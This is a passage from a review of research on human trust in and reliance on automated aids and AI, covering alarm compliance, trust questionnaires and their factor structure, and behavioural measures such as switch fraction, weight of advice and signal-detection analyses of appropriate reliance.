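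Time pressure can make it sensible to ignore an alarm, however the operator feels about the alarm itself. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 people order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm checked a new container every eight seconds. The participants could not check the containers themselves. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alerts were right. Participants responded to more than 90 per cent of the alerts when 70 or 90 per cent were right, but when fewer were right, they responded to roughly the share they believed were right.

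Their trust, however, was lowest when half the alerts were right, and somewhat higher when only 10 per cent were. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarm was. An alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to deal with, since people can ignore it and get on with the orders.

Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that people weighed the likely gains and losses instead of following their trust. The scoring partly supports this. Participants gained 2 points for a right decision about a container and lost 2 for a wrong one. If a share p of alerts is right, responding earns 4p − 2 points on average and ignoring earns 2 − 4p, so responding is better when p is above a half. With 70 per cent of the alerts right, responding to all of them was correct. With 30 per cent right, each response lost 0.8 points on average and took time that participants could have spent on the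 orders. They ignored most of these alerts, but a fully rational participant would have ignored them all.

Having less time may also change what operators rely on. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people used an aid no better when it displayed its confidence in each recommendation. The researchers suspect that this information would help more when people have a second task and less time to check the advice, but they did not test this.

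In Gao and Lee's theory, time pressure also lowers the threshold for switching, so an operator with less time to decide should switch at a smaller difference between trust and self-confidence. Gao and Lee left time limits out of their simulations, so their fit to the plant data does not test this prediction.

### Risk, effort and rules

In the same theory, a risky decision raises the threshold, because people deliberate longer when more is at stake. An operator already using an aid would then need stronger doubts to abandon it, and one working by hand would need more trust to start using it. Risk would therefore make both operators slower to switch. It may also affect whom people trust. Pearson and colleagues found that people who perceived more risk placed more trust in a human adviser.

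*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes an experiment in which operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control of the plant impossible. When disturbances affected manual control, very few switched to automatic, and some carried on by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. People may avoid automation because engaging it takes effort, but effort cannot explain this result, since engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command. Lee and Moray concluded that operators had a bias towards persisting with manual control.

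The effort of deciding may matter more than the effort of pressing keys. Patton cites research in which people who could choose among several levels of automation tended to pick one and stay with it. In the study by Harris and colleagues, people who had trained for seven hours changed levels more often than newcomers, perhaps because they found the choice easier.

Some operators must use an aid whether or not they trust it. If a company requires pilots to engage the autopilot for a whole stage of flight, and they all obey, a pilot who distrusts it will use it as much as one who trusts it. Hoff and Bashir expected trust and reliance to be less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide. Distrust may still affect operators' behaviour in other ways. In the last of his four experiments, Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton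 adds that being forced to depend on a distrusted aid can cause stress, and that the extra monitoring can harm other work.

Parasuraman and Riley named trust, workload and risk as influences on the use of automation, but warned that use is hard to predict because these factors interact and individuals differ greatly.

### Does trust link accuracy to reliance?

People generally trust an accurate aid more and rely on it more. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2015), Eric Chancey and colleagues tested whether they rely on it more because they trust it more. In the study, 44 people flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system gave them advice that was right 60 or 90 per cent of the time. They rated their trust halfway through the session. Trust partly mediated the relationship between the system's accuracy and how often people agreed with it, but not the relationship between accuracy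 and how fast they reacted.

A mediation analysis divides the effect of accuracy on reliance into a part that goes through trust and a part that doesn't. In an invented example, a more accurate aid raises agreement by 25 percentage points and trust by 2 points on a rating scale. Among people using aids of the same accuracy, each extra point of trust goes with 5 more percentage points of agreement. The part that goes through trust is then 2 × 5, or 10 percentage points, and the other 15 are a direct effect, a pattern called partial mediation.

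How much trust mediates the effect of a system's errors on its use may depend on the type of error and on risk. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, tested 88 people with systems prone to either false alarms or misses. False alarms made people comply less with alerts, and trust mediated this effect. Misses made people rely less on the system when it gave no alert, but the evidence favoured no mediation by trust. Some effects mediated by particular bases of trust, such as the system's purpose, appeared only in a group that faced high risk. Chancey (2016), in *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, proposes that trust can mediate only when the operator faces an obvious choice and recognises a risk. An alert gives her such a choice, but she may not decide anything when the system is silent.

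A mediation analysis cannot show that trust causes reliance, because the experimenters controlled the aid's accuracy but not the operators' trust. The link from trust to reliance is a correlation that a third factor could produce, and perceived accuracy is an obvious candidate. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, trust correlated with responses to alerts at 0.35, but perceived accuracy correlated with them at 0.65 and with trust at 0.30. These figures imply that trust carried only about 8 per cent of the link between perceived accuracy and responses. Wiczorek and Manzey found no significant mediation, though a sample of 56 could easily miss an effect that small.

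A trust rating taken halfway through comes before the later behaviour but after the earlier behaviour. A person who got used to agreeing with the aid in the first half may report more trust as a result, and then keep agreeing out of habit. *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (Chancey, 2013), a master's thesis with the same title as the later paper, had already concluded that other variables might predict operators' responses better than trust does.

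A stronger test would change people's trust without changing the aid's accuracy or how accurate they believe it to be. Dzindolet and colleagues partly did this by telling people why an aid might make mistakes, which increased both trust and reliance. But the explanation may also have made people think the aid was more accurate, and that belief could have increased their reliance independently of trust.

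## Measuring trust with questionnaires

To find out whether trust leads to reliance, researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Many researchers write their own questions. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review by Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), reports that the most frequently used questionnaire with a known source is a 12-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000.

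### How Jian and colleagues built their scale

Earlier questionnaires started from theories of trust, such as Muir's three stages, but Jian and her colleagues wanted to start from the words people associate with trust. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), the US Air Force report that preceded the article, describes three studies.

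First, seven graduate students in linguistics or English judged whether 138 words were related to trust, and described trust and distrust in their own words. From these responses, Jian and colleagues drew up a list of 96 words. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, thinking of people, of automated systems or of trust in general. Jian and colleagues kept 30 words with extreme ratings, half positive and half negative. Finally, 30 people rated how similar the two words were in each of the 435 possible pairs.

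Jian and colleagues used cluster analysis to group the words that people judged most alike, then wrote a statement for each of the 12 groups. Deception, lie, falsity and four similar words became "The system is deceptive". The word "entrust" became "I can trust the system". Honesty, friendship, love and three other words became a statement that the system is reliable. Some of the statements fit a person better than a machine. For example, an operator rating a pump alarm has to decide whether it behaves in an underhanded manner.

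The words most closely related to trust were also the least related to distrust, and for automated systems the words' average ratings on the two correlated at −0.95. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, so researchers don't need to measure them separately. But each data point in that correlation is a word, not a person. The result shows that words like "loyalty" and "betray" have opposite meanings, but not that an operator who rates an aid high on trust will rate it low on distrust.

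Jian and colleagues acknowledged that the scale still needed validating. Experts at the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University website that rates questionnaires, credit it with only 6 of 13 good practices. They object that Jian and colleagues tested words but built the scale from statements, and reported no measure of the reliability or validity of its scores. They also suspect that the groups of words behind the statements came from the ratings of trust between people.

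People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five statements express distrust and the other seven express trust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and then average all 12. If D is a person's average rating of the distrust statements and T the average for the trust statements, the score is

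[5(8 − D) + 7T] / 12

A signaller who trusts the route-setting program with punctual trains but is suspicious of it when trains run late might give every statement a 6, which produces a score of 4.3. A new colleague with no strong opinion might average 3 on the trust statements and 1.8 on the distrust statements, and would also score 4.3. The score doesn't distinguish them, which matters only if real operators answer in such different ways.

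### Factor analysis and score reliability

Factor analysis uses the correlations between people's answers to estimate how many different qualities a set of questions measures. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 completed copies of Jian's checklist from 91 people who had worked with autonomous agents in six US Army studies. Ratings of the agent's dependability and reliability correlated at 0.90, and ratings of its deceptiveness and underhandedness correlated at 0.76. But ratings of deceptiveness, once reversed, correlated with ratings of reliability at only 0.48.

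Answers agree much better within each set of statements than between the two sets. This pattern is easier to explain with two related underlying qualities, or factors, than with one. An exploratory factor analysis uses the data to estimate the number of factors, while a confirmatory one tests how closely factors specified in advance reproduce the correlations between answers.

Score reliability is a separate matter. For a questionnaire, researchers usually report internal consistency, meaning how far the answers to different questions agree, in the form of Cronbach's alpha. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, explain it as the average result of splitting the questions into two halves in every possible way and comparing people's scores on the halves. If there are k questions and their average correlation is r, then, in its standardised form,

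alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the questions in a scale have an average correlation of 0.5 with each other, Cronbach's alpha is 0.75 for three questions and 0.92 for twelve. Razin and Feigh recommend an alpha of at least 0.8 for an established scale, but warn against values above 0.95 because several of the questions are then probably the same question reworded.

A high alpha does not prove that a scale measures only one thing. Suppose five distrust statements and seven trust statements correlate at 0.8 within each set but only 0.4 between the sets. The average correlation is 0.59, and alpha for all 12 statements is 0.94, although the statements clearly form two factors.

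### One factor or two

Scharowski and colleagues tested Jian's checklist on 1,485 US adults recruited online. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. The car either drove safely through a city or approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants rated the checklist's 12 statements, with "AI" in place of "system".

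The table compares how well one-factor and two-factor models fitted the answers. The CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which no answers are related, and the SRMR and RMSEA measure the remaining mismatch between the model and the answers.

| Measure of fit | Desired value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | At least 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.952 |
| SRMR | At most 0.08 | 0.085 | 0.051 |
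| RMSEA | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |

A single trust factor missed all three targets. Separate factors for trust and distrust met two, so they describe the answers better, though not perfectly. Internal consistency was good within each set of statements (an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust). Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report trust and distrust as separate scores and never to combine them.

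Wright and colleagues also found two factors, which correlated at 0.56 after they reversed the distrust ratings. They cite an earlier study by Spain and colleagues, in which 60 students monitored a display with an automated aid, and two related factors again fitted best.

These results show that people's answers fall into two sets, but they don't explain why. Scharowski and colleagues argue that distrust is more than a lack of trust, and give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts it to find scientific literature. But that person may have different levels of trust in two functions, which a researcher could find out by asking about each function separately.

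The wording of the statements could also explain why trust and distrust appear to be separate. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which raises both scores and makes trust and distrust look less like opposites. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that wording has produced misleading factors in questionnaires about usability and website design. They argue, however, that there are theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust.

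Their evidence from emotions does not settle the question either. Positive feelings had a stronger positive correlation with trust than negative correlation with distrust, and negative feelings had a stronger positive correlation with distrust than negative correlation with trust. A habit of giving high ratings could produce both results, because it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. The videos also moved the two scores in opposite directions by nearly equal amounts, as one would expect if trust and distrust were opposites. When the chatbot failed instead of doing well, average trust was 2.57 points lower and distrust 2.50 points higher. For the car, the differences were 2.04 and 2.05.

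Wright and colleagues' data are slight evidence against the idea that wording explains the two factors. Before the analysis, they removed forms on which people had given the same answer to every statement, or mostly the same answer to both sets. This should have excluded the most obvious cases of people agreeing with everything, but two factors still appeared. The rule may also have excluded people who really trusted and distrusted the agent at once.

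A better test would add favourably worded statements about deception, such as "The system is honest". Answers to these should correlate most strongly with answers to the other statements about deception if distrust is a separate attitude, and with answers to the other favourable statements if wording explains the two factors.

### The Melbourne validation

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, by researchers at the University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide and Australia's national science agency, agrees with Scharowski and colleagues about the two factors but not the scoring. In each of the first two studies, 270 people read a short description of an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. The AI described had performed well or badly in the first study, and had acted with or without integrity in the second. For example, the phone-plan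 assistant without integrity had listed sponsored plans first without telling the user.

People trusted the better AI more in every case, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. An exploratory analysis of the first study pointed to two factors, and a two-factor model fitted the data from the second study adequately. The researchers did not test how well a one-factor model fitted.

They nevertheless averaged all 12 statements into one score. They justified this by the score's high internal consistency, an alpha of 0.94, but the invented example above shows that two clear factors can produce the same value. Their stronger argument is that the two factors may come from the reversed statements, or that both may reflect a more general attitude of trust.

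A combined score can be useful even if trust and distrust are separate factors. Wright and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 20 people worked with an agent in four conditions. The combined score was lower when people had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning than when the agent filled them in from their input (p < .01). With separate scores, the drop in trust was only marginally significant (p < .06), and distrust did not change detectably. A score based on more questions is usually less noisy, so combining related scores may help researchers detect a difference they would otherwise miss. But a combined score can hide mixed opinions, so it makes sense to report both separate scores alongside it.

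The statement about familiarity fits poorly under either method of scoring, since an operator can be very familiar with a bad aid. In the Melbourne studies, it correlated with the rest of the scale at only 0.33 to 0.39, while "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.84 or more. Some students in Jian's first study rated familiarity as unrelated to trust, but Jian and colleagues kept it because earlier questionnaires had used it.

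### Positive bias and altered wording

In *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) tested Jian's checklist for bias and found that it skews people's answers towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports in which it was used unaltered.

How much this bias matters depends on how a researcher uses the scores. Suppose it adds half a point to everyone's score (an invented value). An aid that averages 4.3 would then average 3.8 without the bias, which is below the midpoint of the scale, so a researcher who concluded that operators trusted it on balance would be wrong. The difference between two aids' average scores would stay the same. But if the bias is larger for bad aids than for good ones, it will make that difference look smaller than it is. People can still give low ratings despite the bias, since Scharowski and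 colleagues' participants gave the failing car and chatbot average trust scores of about 2.

Many researchers also change the statements. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do so, often by replacing "the system" with the name of a particular technology. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated questionnaire. These changes and the different scoring methods make it hard to compare a score of 5 in one experiment with a score of 5 in another.

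### Shorter scales and single questions

Twelve statements take too long to rate in the middle of most tasks, so the Melbourne researchers produced a short form. It has three statements, which cover whether the person is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. In two further studies, with about 180 people each, the short form distinguished good from bad versions of the phone-plan assistant at least as clearly as the full scale did. It contains no distrust statements, so it cannot detect when an operator both trusts and distrusts an aid.

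The short form's alpha was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of more than 0.9 between the three statements, so people gave nearly the same answer to all three. Using only one statement would probably lose little consistency.

Kohn and colleagues found that researchers most often write their own trust questions, typically a single one about how much the person trusts the system. Even those who adopted longer scales by Muir and Moray or Lee and Moray often kept only the question about trust. A single question is quick, but each operator has to decide what "trust" means. One may think of how often the aid is right, and another of whether she would leave it running unattended. Researchers also cannot calculate internal consistency from one question, and they would have to ask it again to learn how much of the answer is noise.

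Researchers can measure trust repeatedly during a task with a single question, as Yang and colleagues did, but the interruptions may affect that trust. An operator who has to rate an aid after every answer may think about its errors more than she otherwise would.

A quicker method is to ask people only whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same. Kohn and colleagues trace it to Desai's work in 2012. The reports can mislead because they omit the size of each change. Suppose an aid is right seven times in ten, and the operator reports a rise after each success and a fall after each failure. She reports four more rises than falls, but at the average rates in Yang and colleagues' experiment, her trust would have fallen overall, because a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it.

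### Propensity scales and newer questionnaires

Propensity scales measure a person's attitudes to automation in general, so researchers can use them before the person has seen the aid. One of the earliest, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale of 1993, has 20 items, including some about everyday devices such as cash machines. Scores on these scales do not show what a person thinks of a particular aid.

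Moritz Körber's Trust in Automation scale has 19 items. Besides trust, they cover how competent and how familiar the system is, how well the person understands it, and what its developers intended. According to the database's entry, *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), Körber defined trust as an attitude of willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. The reviewers gave his scale 62 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for Jian's, but they judged that the final items did not capture his definition.

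The Trust in Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, has nine items about how well people understand a system and how well it performs. Schaefer's scale for robots is unusual because people estimate what percentage of the time a robot will behave in certain ways. It has 40 items, and a 14-item version suits automation without a body.

| Instrument | What people rate | When | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
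| Jian's checklist | Trust and distrust of one system | After a block of trials or at the end | Changes during the task, and differences between the system's functions |
| Single question | Overall trust | At any time | Reasons for trust, and what each person means by it |
| Repeated ratings | Trust at that moment | During the task | Reasons for trust, and how it would have developed without interruptions |
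| Reports of change | Whether trust has risen or fallen | On a cue, or whenever it changes | The size of the change |
| Propensity scales | Automation in general | Before use | Opinions of the particular aid |
| Körber's scale | The system, its developers and the person's trust | Outside the task, because of its length | Changes during the task |
| TOAST | Understanding and performance | Outside the task, because of its length | Trust itself, as distinct from two of its causes |
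| Schaefer's scale | How often a robot will behave in certain ways | Before and after use | Changes in between |

### How far the instruments overlap

Researchers have produced many trust questionnaires that use different names for similar ideas, so it is hard to tell whether two of them measure the same thing. Razin and Feigh compared the most cited and best validated ones, matched terms that differ in name but not in meaning, and pooled the results of studies that had used the questionnaires. They concluded that the questionnaires capture parts of one common mental model of trust, even though researchers define trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation or a willingness.

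According to Kohn and colleagues' descriptions, nearly all the main scales cover how well the system works, under the name of competence, reliability, dependability or performance. They differ more on other subjects. Körber's scale and TOAST both cover understanding of the system, which Jian's does not. Körber's also covers the developers' intentions, while Jian's covers deception and harm. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, designed for robots, includes moral qualities, but people can skip any question that doesn't apply to the machine, so an operator rating an alarm could skip the moral ones.

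Scores from questionnaires based on the same model are therefore not interchangeable. A signaller may think that the route-setting program usually chooses well but have no idea how it chooses. On TOAST, she would score high for performance and low for understanding. Jian's checklist would record her good opinion of the program's performance but not her lack of understanding.

Many of the questions also measure beliefs that lead to trust, rather than trust itself. Jian's statement that the system is reliable expresses a belief about the system, while the statement "I can trust the system" is closer to an attitude. The belief and the attitude usually go together, as the Melbourne short form shows, but an operator may believe that an aid is right 95 per cent of the time and still not trust it with a decision that could kill someone.

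### What a trust score can tell

A trust score summarises how favourably a person regards a whole system when asked. Scores can show that one group trusts an aid more than another group does, or that people trust a good aid more than a bad one, as they did in both validations of Jian's checklist with AI. But the good and bad AIs in those validations were very different, so the results provide little evidence of whether the scale would detect a drop in accuracy from 95 to 90 per cent.

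Most researchers ask operators to rate their trust after the task, when they already know how it turned out. Outcome bias seemed to affect Yang and colleagues' participants from trial to trial. If it also affects final ratings, an operator's rating partly reflects her luck and may differ from the trust she had when deciding whether to use the aid.

A score also does not show whether the trust is justified, because no rule converts points on the scale into accuracy. A score of 5 out of 7 may be too high for an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time and too low for one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Percentages, such as those on Schaefer's scale, are easier to check. If an operator expects an aid to be right 90 per cent of the time and it has been right 70 per cent of the time according to its records, she expects too much of it. However, this comparison covers only the aid's overall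 accuracy, and she may still know exactly which cases it gets wrong.

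## Measuring reliance from behaviour

A trust score does not show how often an operator uses an aid, so many experiments also record what operators do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists nine kinds of behaviour and four kinds of bodily signal that researchers have treated as signs of trust. The behaviours are better seen as measures of reliance, because workload, risk and self-confidence also affect them. Measured reliance also depends heavily on what the researcher counts.

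### Switching the aid on and overriding it

When automation runs until someone stops it, a computer can log when the operator switches it on and off. Ranes and colleagues kept such a log while 17 aviators performed four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and dealing with communications. For each task, they recorded the share of time the automation was on, whether the aviator switched it on unprompted (delegation), and whether the aviator switched it on after a prompt, which appeared when performance on the task fell below a set level.

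Delegation depended mainly on the task. Each aviator completed four runs, for a total of 68. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 runs and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Acceptance of prompts did not vary by task, but it rose with workload. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. If a researcher had measured only one of these behaviours, that choice would have determined whether task or workload appeared to affect reliance.

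Delegating was also associated with more total time on automation than accepting a prompt. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that operators' freedom to choose matters, but timing may explain part of the difference. An aviator can delegate in the first second of a five-minute run, whereas a prompt appears only after performance has slipped, when less of the run is left. An aviator who delegates early may never see a prompt, so it makes sense to count accepted prompts as a share of the prompts each aviator received.

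The length of time an aid is switched on does not show whether the operator was monitoring it. An aviator who leaves the automation running for three minutes may be concentrating on something else or watching it the whole time. Using the automation did not reduce the aviators' workload ratings, and Ranes and colleagues suspect that the aviators kept monitoring it.

An override is easier to interpret, because the operator has to act. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites research on self-parking cars in which drivers who distrusted the system more took over more often. But the number of overrides also depends on how often the aid goes wrong. A signaller may step in ten times on a chaotic evening and twice on a quiet one without changing her mind about the program. Researchers can solve this in a simulator by showing every operator the same faults, but in a control room they would have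 to judge afterwards which of the program's choices needed an override.

Some researchers instead use a separate game, played after people have worked with a machine. Players receive some money and may send part of it to the machine, knowing that the amount they send could triple. The researchers use that amount as the measure of trust. Sending money is a risk, but a signaller who would send money to her program might still not let it control a busy junction.

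### Why agreement misleads

One measure of reliance on an aid that gives recommendations is how often the operator's decision matches the aid's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) calls this the agreement fraction and defines it as the number of matching decisions divided by the total number of decisions. A high agreement fraction is not enough to show reliance, because an operator and an aid that are both usually right will usually agree, even if the operator ignores the aid.

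When there are only two possible answers, as with the blue and orange squares, the operator and the aid agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If the aid is right 80 per cent of the time, the operator working alone is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, an operator who ignores the aid will still agree with it in 62 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3).

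If g is the share of cases in which the operator and the aid agree by coincidence, and the operator adopts the aid's answer in a share s of the remaining cases, total agreement is g + (1 − g)s. The table shows total agreement for three operators with the same aid.

| Operator's accuracy alone | Agreement if she ignores the aid | Agreement if she adopts half of the answers that differ from hers |
|---|---|---|
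| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 70% | 62% | 81% |
| 90% | 74% | 87% |

A skilled operator who ignores the aid agrees with it 74 per cent of the time, while an operator who can only guess, and who switches to the aid's answer in half the cases where they first disagree, agrees with it 75 per cent of the time. The agreement measure therefore gives them almost the same reliance score, although only the second operator relies on the aid.

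A researcher could subtract the agreement expected by coincidence, but that amount depends on how often the operator and the aid make mistakes on the same cases. Without any influence, they would agree 90 per cent of the time if the operator erred on every case where the aid did, and 50 per cent if they never erred on the same case. Some overlap is likely, because a blurred image is hard for people and programs alike. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions about matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest, and found that when the AI was wrong, people who had not seen its answer tended to make the same choice.

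Joint performance has the same flaw as agreement. Some researchers give people a perfectly accurate aid and use the team's score to measure how far people follow it. But that score is just how often the operator and the aid agree, and an operator who is right 90 per cent of the time alone will score 90 per cent without looking at the aid.

### Asking for an answer before the advice

Researchers can separate influence from coincidence by asking the operator for an answer, showing her the aid's advice, and letting her answer again. Schemmer and colleagues took this procedure from research on advice between people. They leave out the cases where the aid confirms the operator's first answer, because nobody can tell whether she then kept it on the aid's authority or her own. What remains are the disagreements, and the switch fraction is

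number of switches to the aid's answer / number of initial disagreements

An operator who ignores the aid scores 0, however often the two agree, and one who switches to the aid's answer in half of their disagreements scores 0.5. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. Their figures imply that people switched to the AI's answer in about 29 per cent of those cases.

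The procedure may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may anchor their final decision in their first guess, and point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's advice. A baggage screener who has just entered "no weapon" may stick to that answer, even if she would have answered differently had the aid's verdict appeared with the image. The switch fraction would then understate her reliance at work. Answering first may also make her study the image more carefully, which could make her a better judge of the advice than she normally is.

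Some switches to the aid's answer are not caused by its advice. People who answer the same question twice sometimes change their minds, and when there are only two possible answers, anyone who changes their answer after disagreeing with the aid is counted as switching to the aid's answer. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by having another group answer twice without advice.

Researchers can also compare groups instead of asking screeners for a first answer before showing the advice. They might show two groups the same image, telling one that the aid detected a weapon and the other that it didn't. If 70 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second answer "weapon", the advice made a difference of 30 percentage points. This avoids anchoring, but it measures the effect for that image rather than for each screener, so researchers cannot compare it with a screener's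 trust score.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice. Scharowski and colleagues measured this for rents, and the general formula is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, credits the measure to Harvey and Fischer. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first estimate, and 1 means that she adopted the advice. A negative weight means that she moved away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means that she went past it. If the only answers are yes and no, every disagreement gives a weight of 0 or 1, so the average weight equals the switch fraction, which is the share of disagreements in which she switched to the advice.

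The formula gives no result when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero. It gives erratic results when the two are close. Someone who estimates 100, receives advice of 102 and settles on 105 has a weight of 2.5, although she changed her estimate by only 5 per cent. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) deals with this in two ways. The first leaves out rounds where the gap between the first estimate and the advice is less than five units, sets weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, and averages them. The second fits a single weight to all rounds together, which in effect counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap.

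Averaging the weights from each round can give a very different result from fitting a single weight to all rounds. Suppose a person closes a gap of 6 units completely in one round and moves 4 units across a gap of 20 in another. Her weights are 1 and 0.2, so their average is 0.6, but the fitted weight is (36 × 1 + 400 × 0.2) / 436, or about 0.27. Setting negative weights to 0 can also make advice appear to have influence when it had none. If someone's estimates vary at random, giving weights of −0.4 and 0.4, the true average is 0 but the trimmed average is 0.2.

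*Stuck on Suggestions* cites the view that moving halfway is generally a rational use of independent, well-meant advice. Strictly, that is right when the adviser and the person are equally accurate. If their errors are independent and neither tends to err in one direction, the best weight is

(operator's typical error)² / [(operator's typical error)² + (aid's typical error)²]

An operator should give her aid's advice a weight of 0.8 if its errors are half the size of her own, and 0.2 if they are twice the size. A weight of 0.5 would be too little reliance in the first case and too much in the second. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the weight of advice and the switch fraction describe how people rely on an AI, but that measuring whether they rely on it appropriately is harder.

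### When ignoring an alert is sensible

For alarms, the usual measures are alert compliance (the share of alerts on which the operator acts) and non-alert reliance (the share of silent periods in which she takes no action). A rate of 100 per cent is not the ideal for either measure.

When faults are rare, most of an alarm's alerts can be false. If 2 per cent of checks involve a fault, and an alarm detects 95 per cent of faults but also sounds in 5 per cent of checks where there is no fault, only about 28 per cent of its alerts are true. An operator who has other evidence, such as a gauge reading, may do best to ignore some alerts.

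Signal detection theory, which describes decisions based on uncertain evidence, shows how many. The operator has to compare how probable the gauge reading would be if there were a fault with how probable it would be if there were none. She should act when the first probability divided by the second, the likelihood ratio, exceeds a threshold:

β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a needless response / cost of a missed fault]

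Here p is the probability of a fault before she looks at the gauge, and each cost is the loss compared with making the right decision. An alert raises p and so lowers the threshold, while the absence of an alert does the opposite.

| What the operator knows | Probability of a fault | Threshold if both mistakes cost the same | Threshold if a missed fault costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
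| No alarm fitted | 2% | 49 | 4.9 |
| The alarm has given an alert | 28% | 2.6 | 0.26 |
| The alarm is silent | 0.1% | 931 | 93 |

If a missed fault and a needless response are equally bad, the operator should act on an alert only when the gauge reading is at least 2.6 times as likely with a fault as without one. If a missed fault is ten times as bad, she should act unless the reading is more than about four times as likely without a fault as with one. Without a gauge, her likelihood ratio is always 1, so she should act on every alert if a missed fault is more than 2.6 times as bad as a needless response, and on none otherwise.

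How many alerts the operator should act on also depends on her gauge. Assume its readings are normally distributed, average two standard deviations higher when there is a fault, and have errors unrelated to the alarm's. She should then act on about 25 per cent of alerts if missing a fault is as bad as responding needlessly, and about 54 per cent if it is ten times as bad. A researcher who doesn't know how bad each error is can't tell whether an alert compliance of 25 per cent is ideal or far too low.

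The rate also does not show which alerts she acts on. With equal costs, the operator who uses her gauge well acts on a quarter of the alerts and catches 70 per cent of the faults among all the alerts. An operator who acted on a random quarter would have the same alert compliance but catch only a quarter of the faults.

A better measure of the alarm's influence is how far it moves the operator's threshold. In both cost columns of the table, the threshold during silence is 361 times the threshold after an alert. The base rate and the costs cancel out, and the ratio depends only on the alarm's hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

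[h / (1 − h)] × [(1 − f) / f]

Researchers can estimate an operator's two thresholds from her hits and false alarms after alerts and during silence. If the ratio between them is well below 361, she gives the alarm too little weight, whether she is cautious or bold. Estimating the ratio requires many cases, because this alarm is silent during only ten faults in 10,000 checks.

### Appropriate reliance

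To judge whether people rely on an aid appropriately, researchers also need to know which of its answers were right. The table separates right answers from wrong ones for Berger and colleagues' datasets. In every 1,000 cases, the AI contradicted the person's first answer with a right answer about 210 times and with a wrong one about 130 times.

| Advice that contradicted the first answer | Accepted | Rejected |
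|---|---|---|
| Right (210 cases) | 71 | 139 (under-reliance) |
| Wrong (130 cases) | 26 (over-reliance) | 104 |

Schemmer and colleagues turn each row into a score. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct opposing advice that people accept, here 34 per cent. Relative self-reliance is the share of wrong opposing advice that they reject, here 80 per cent. Both scores are needed to describe someone's behaviour, because a person who accepts all advice without judging it scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who rejects all of it scores the reverse.

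Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate people's judgement of the advice from their general willingness to take it. If A is the share of right advice people accept, B is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

d′ = z(A) − z(B)

c = −½[z(A) + z(B)]

The value d′ is 0 if people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and grows as they get better at telling right advice from wrong. A positive c means they lean towards rejecting advice. The pooled acceptance rates, 34 per cent for right advice and 20 per cent for wrong advice, give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people could barely tell the two apart and tended to stick to their own answers.

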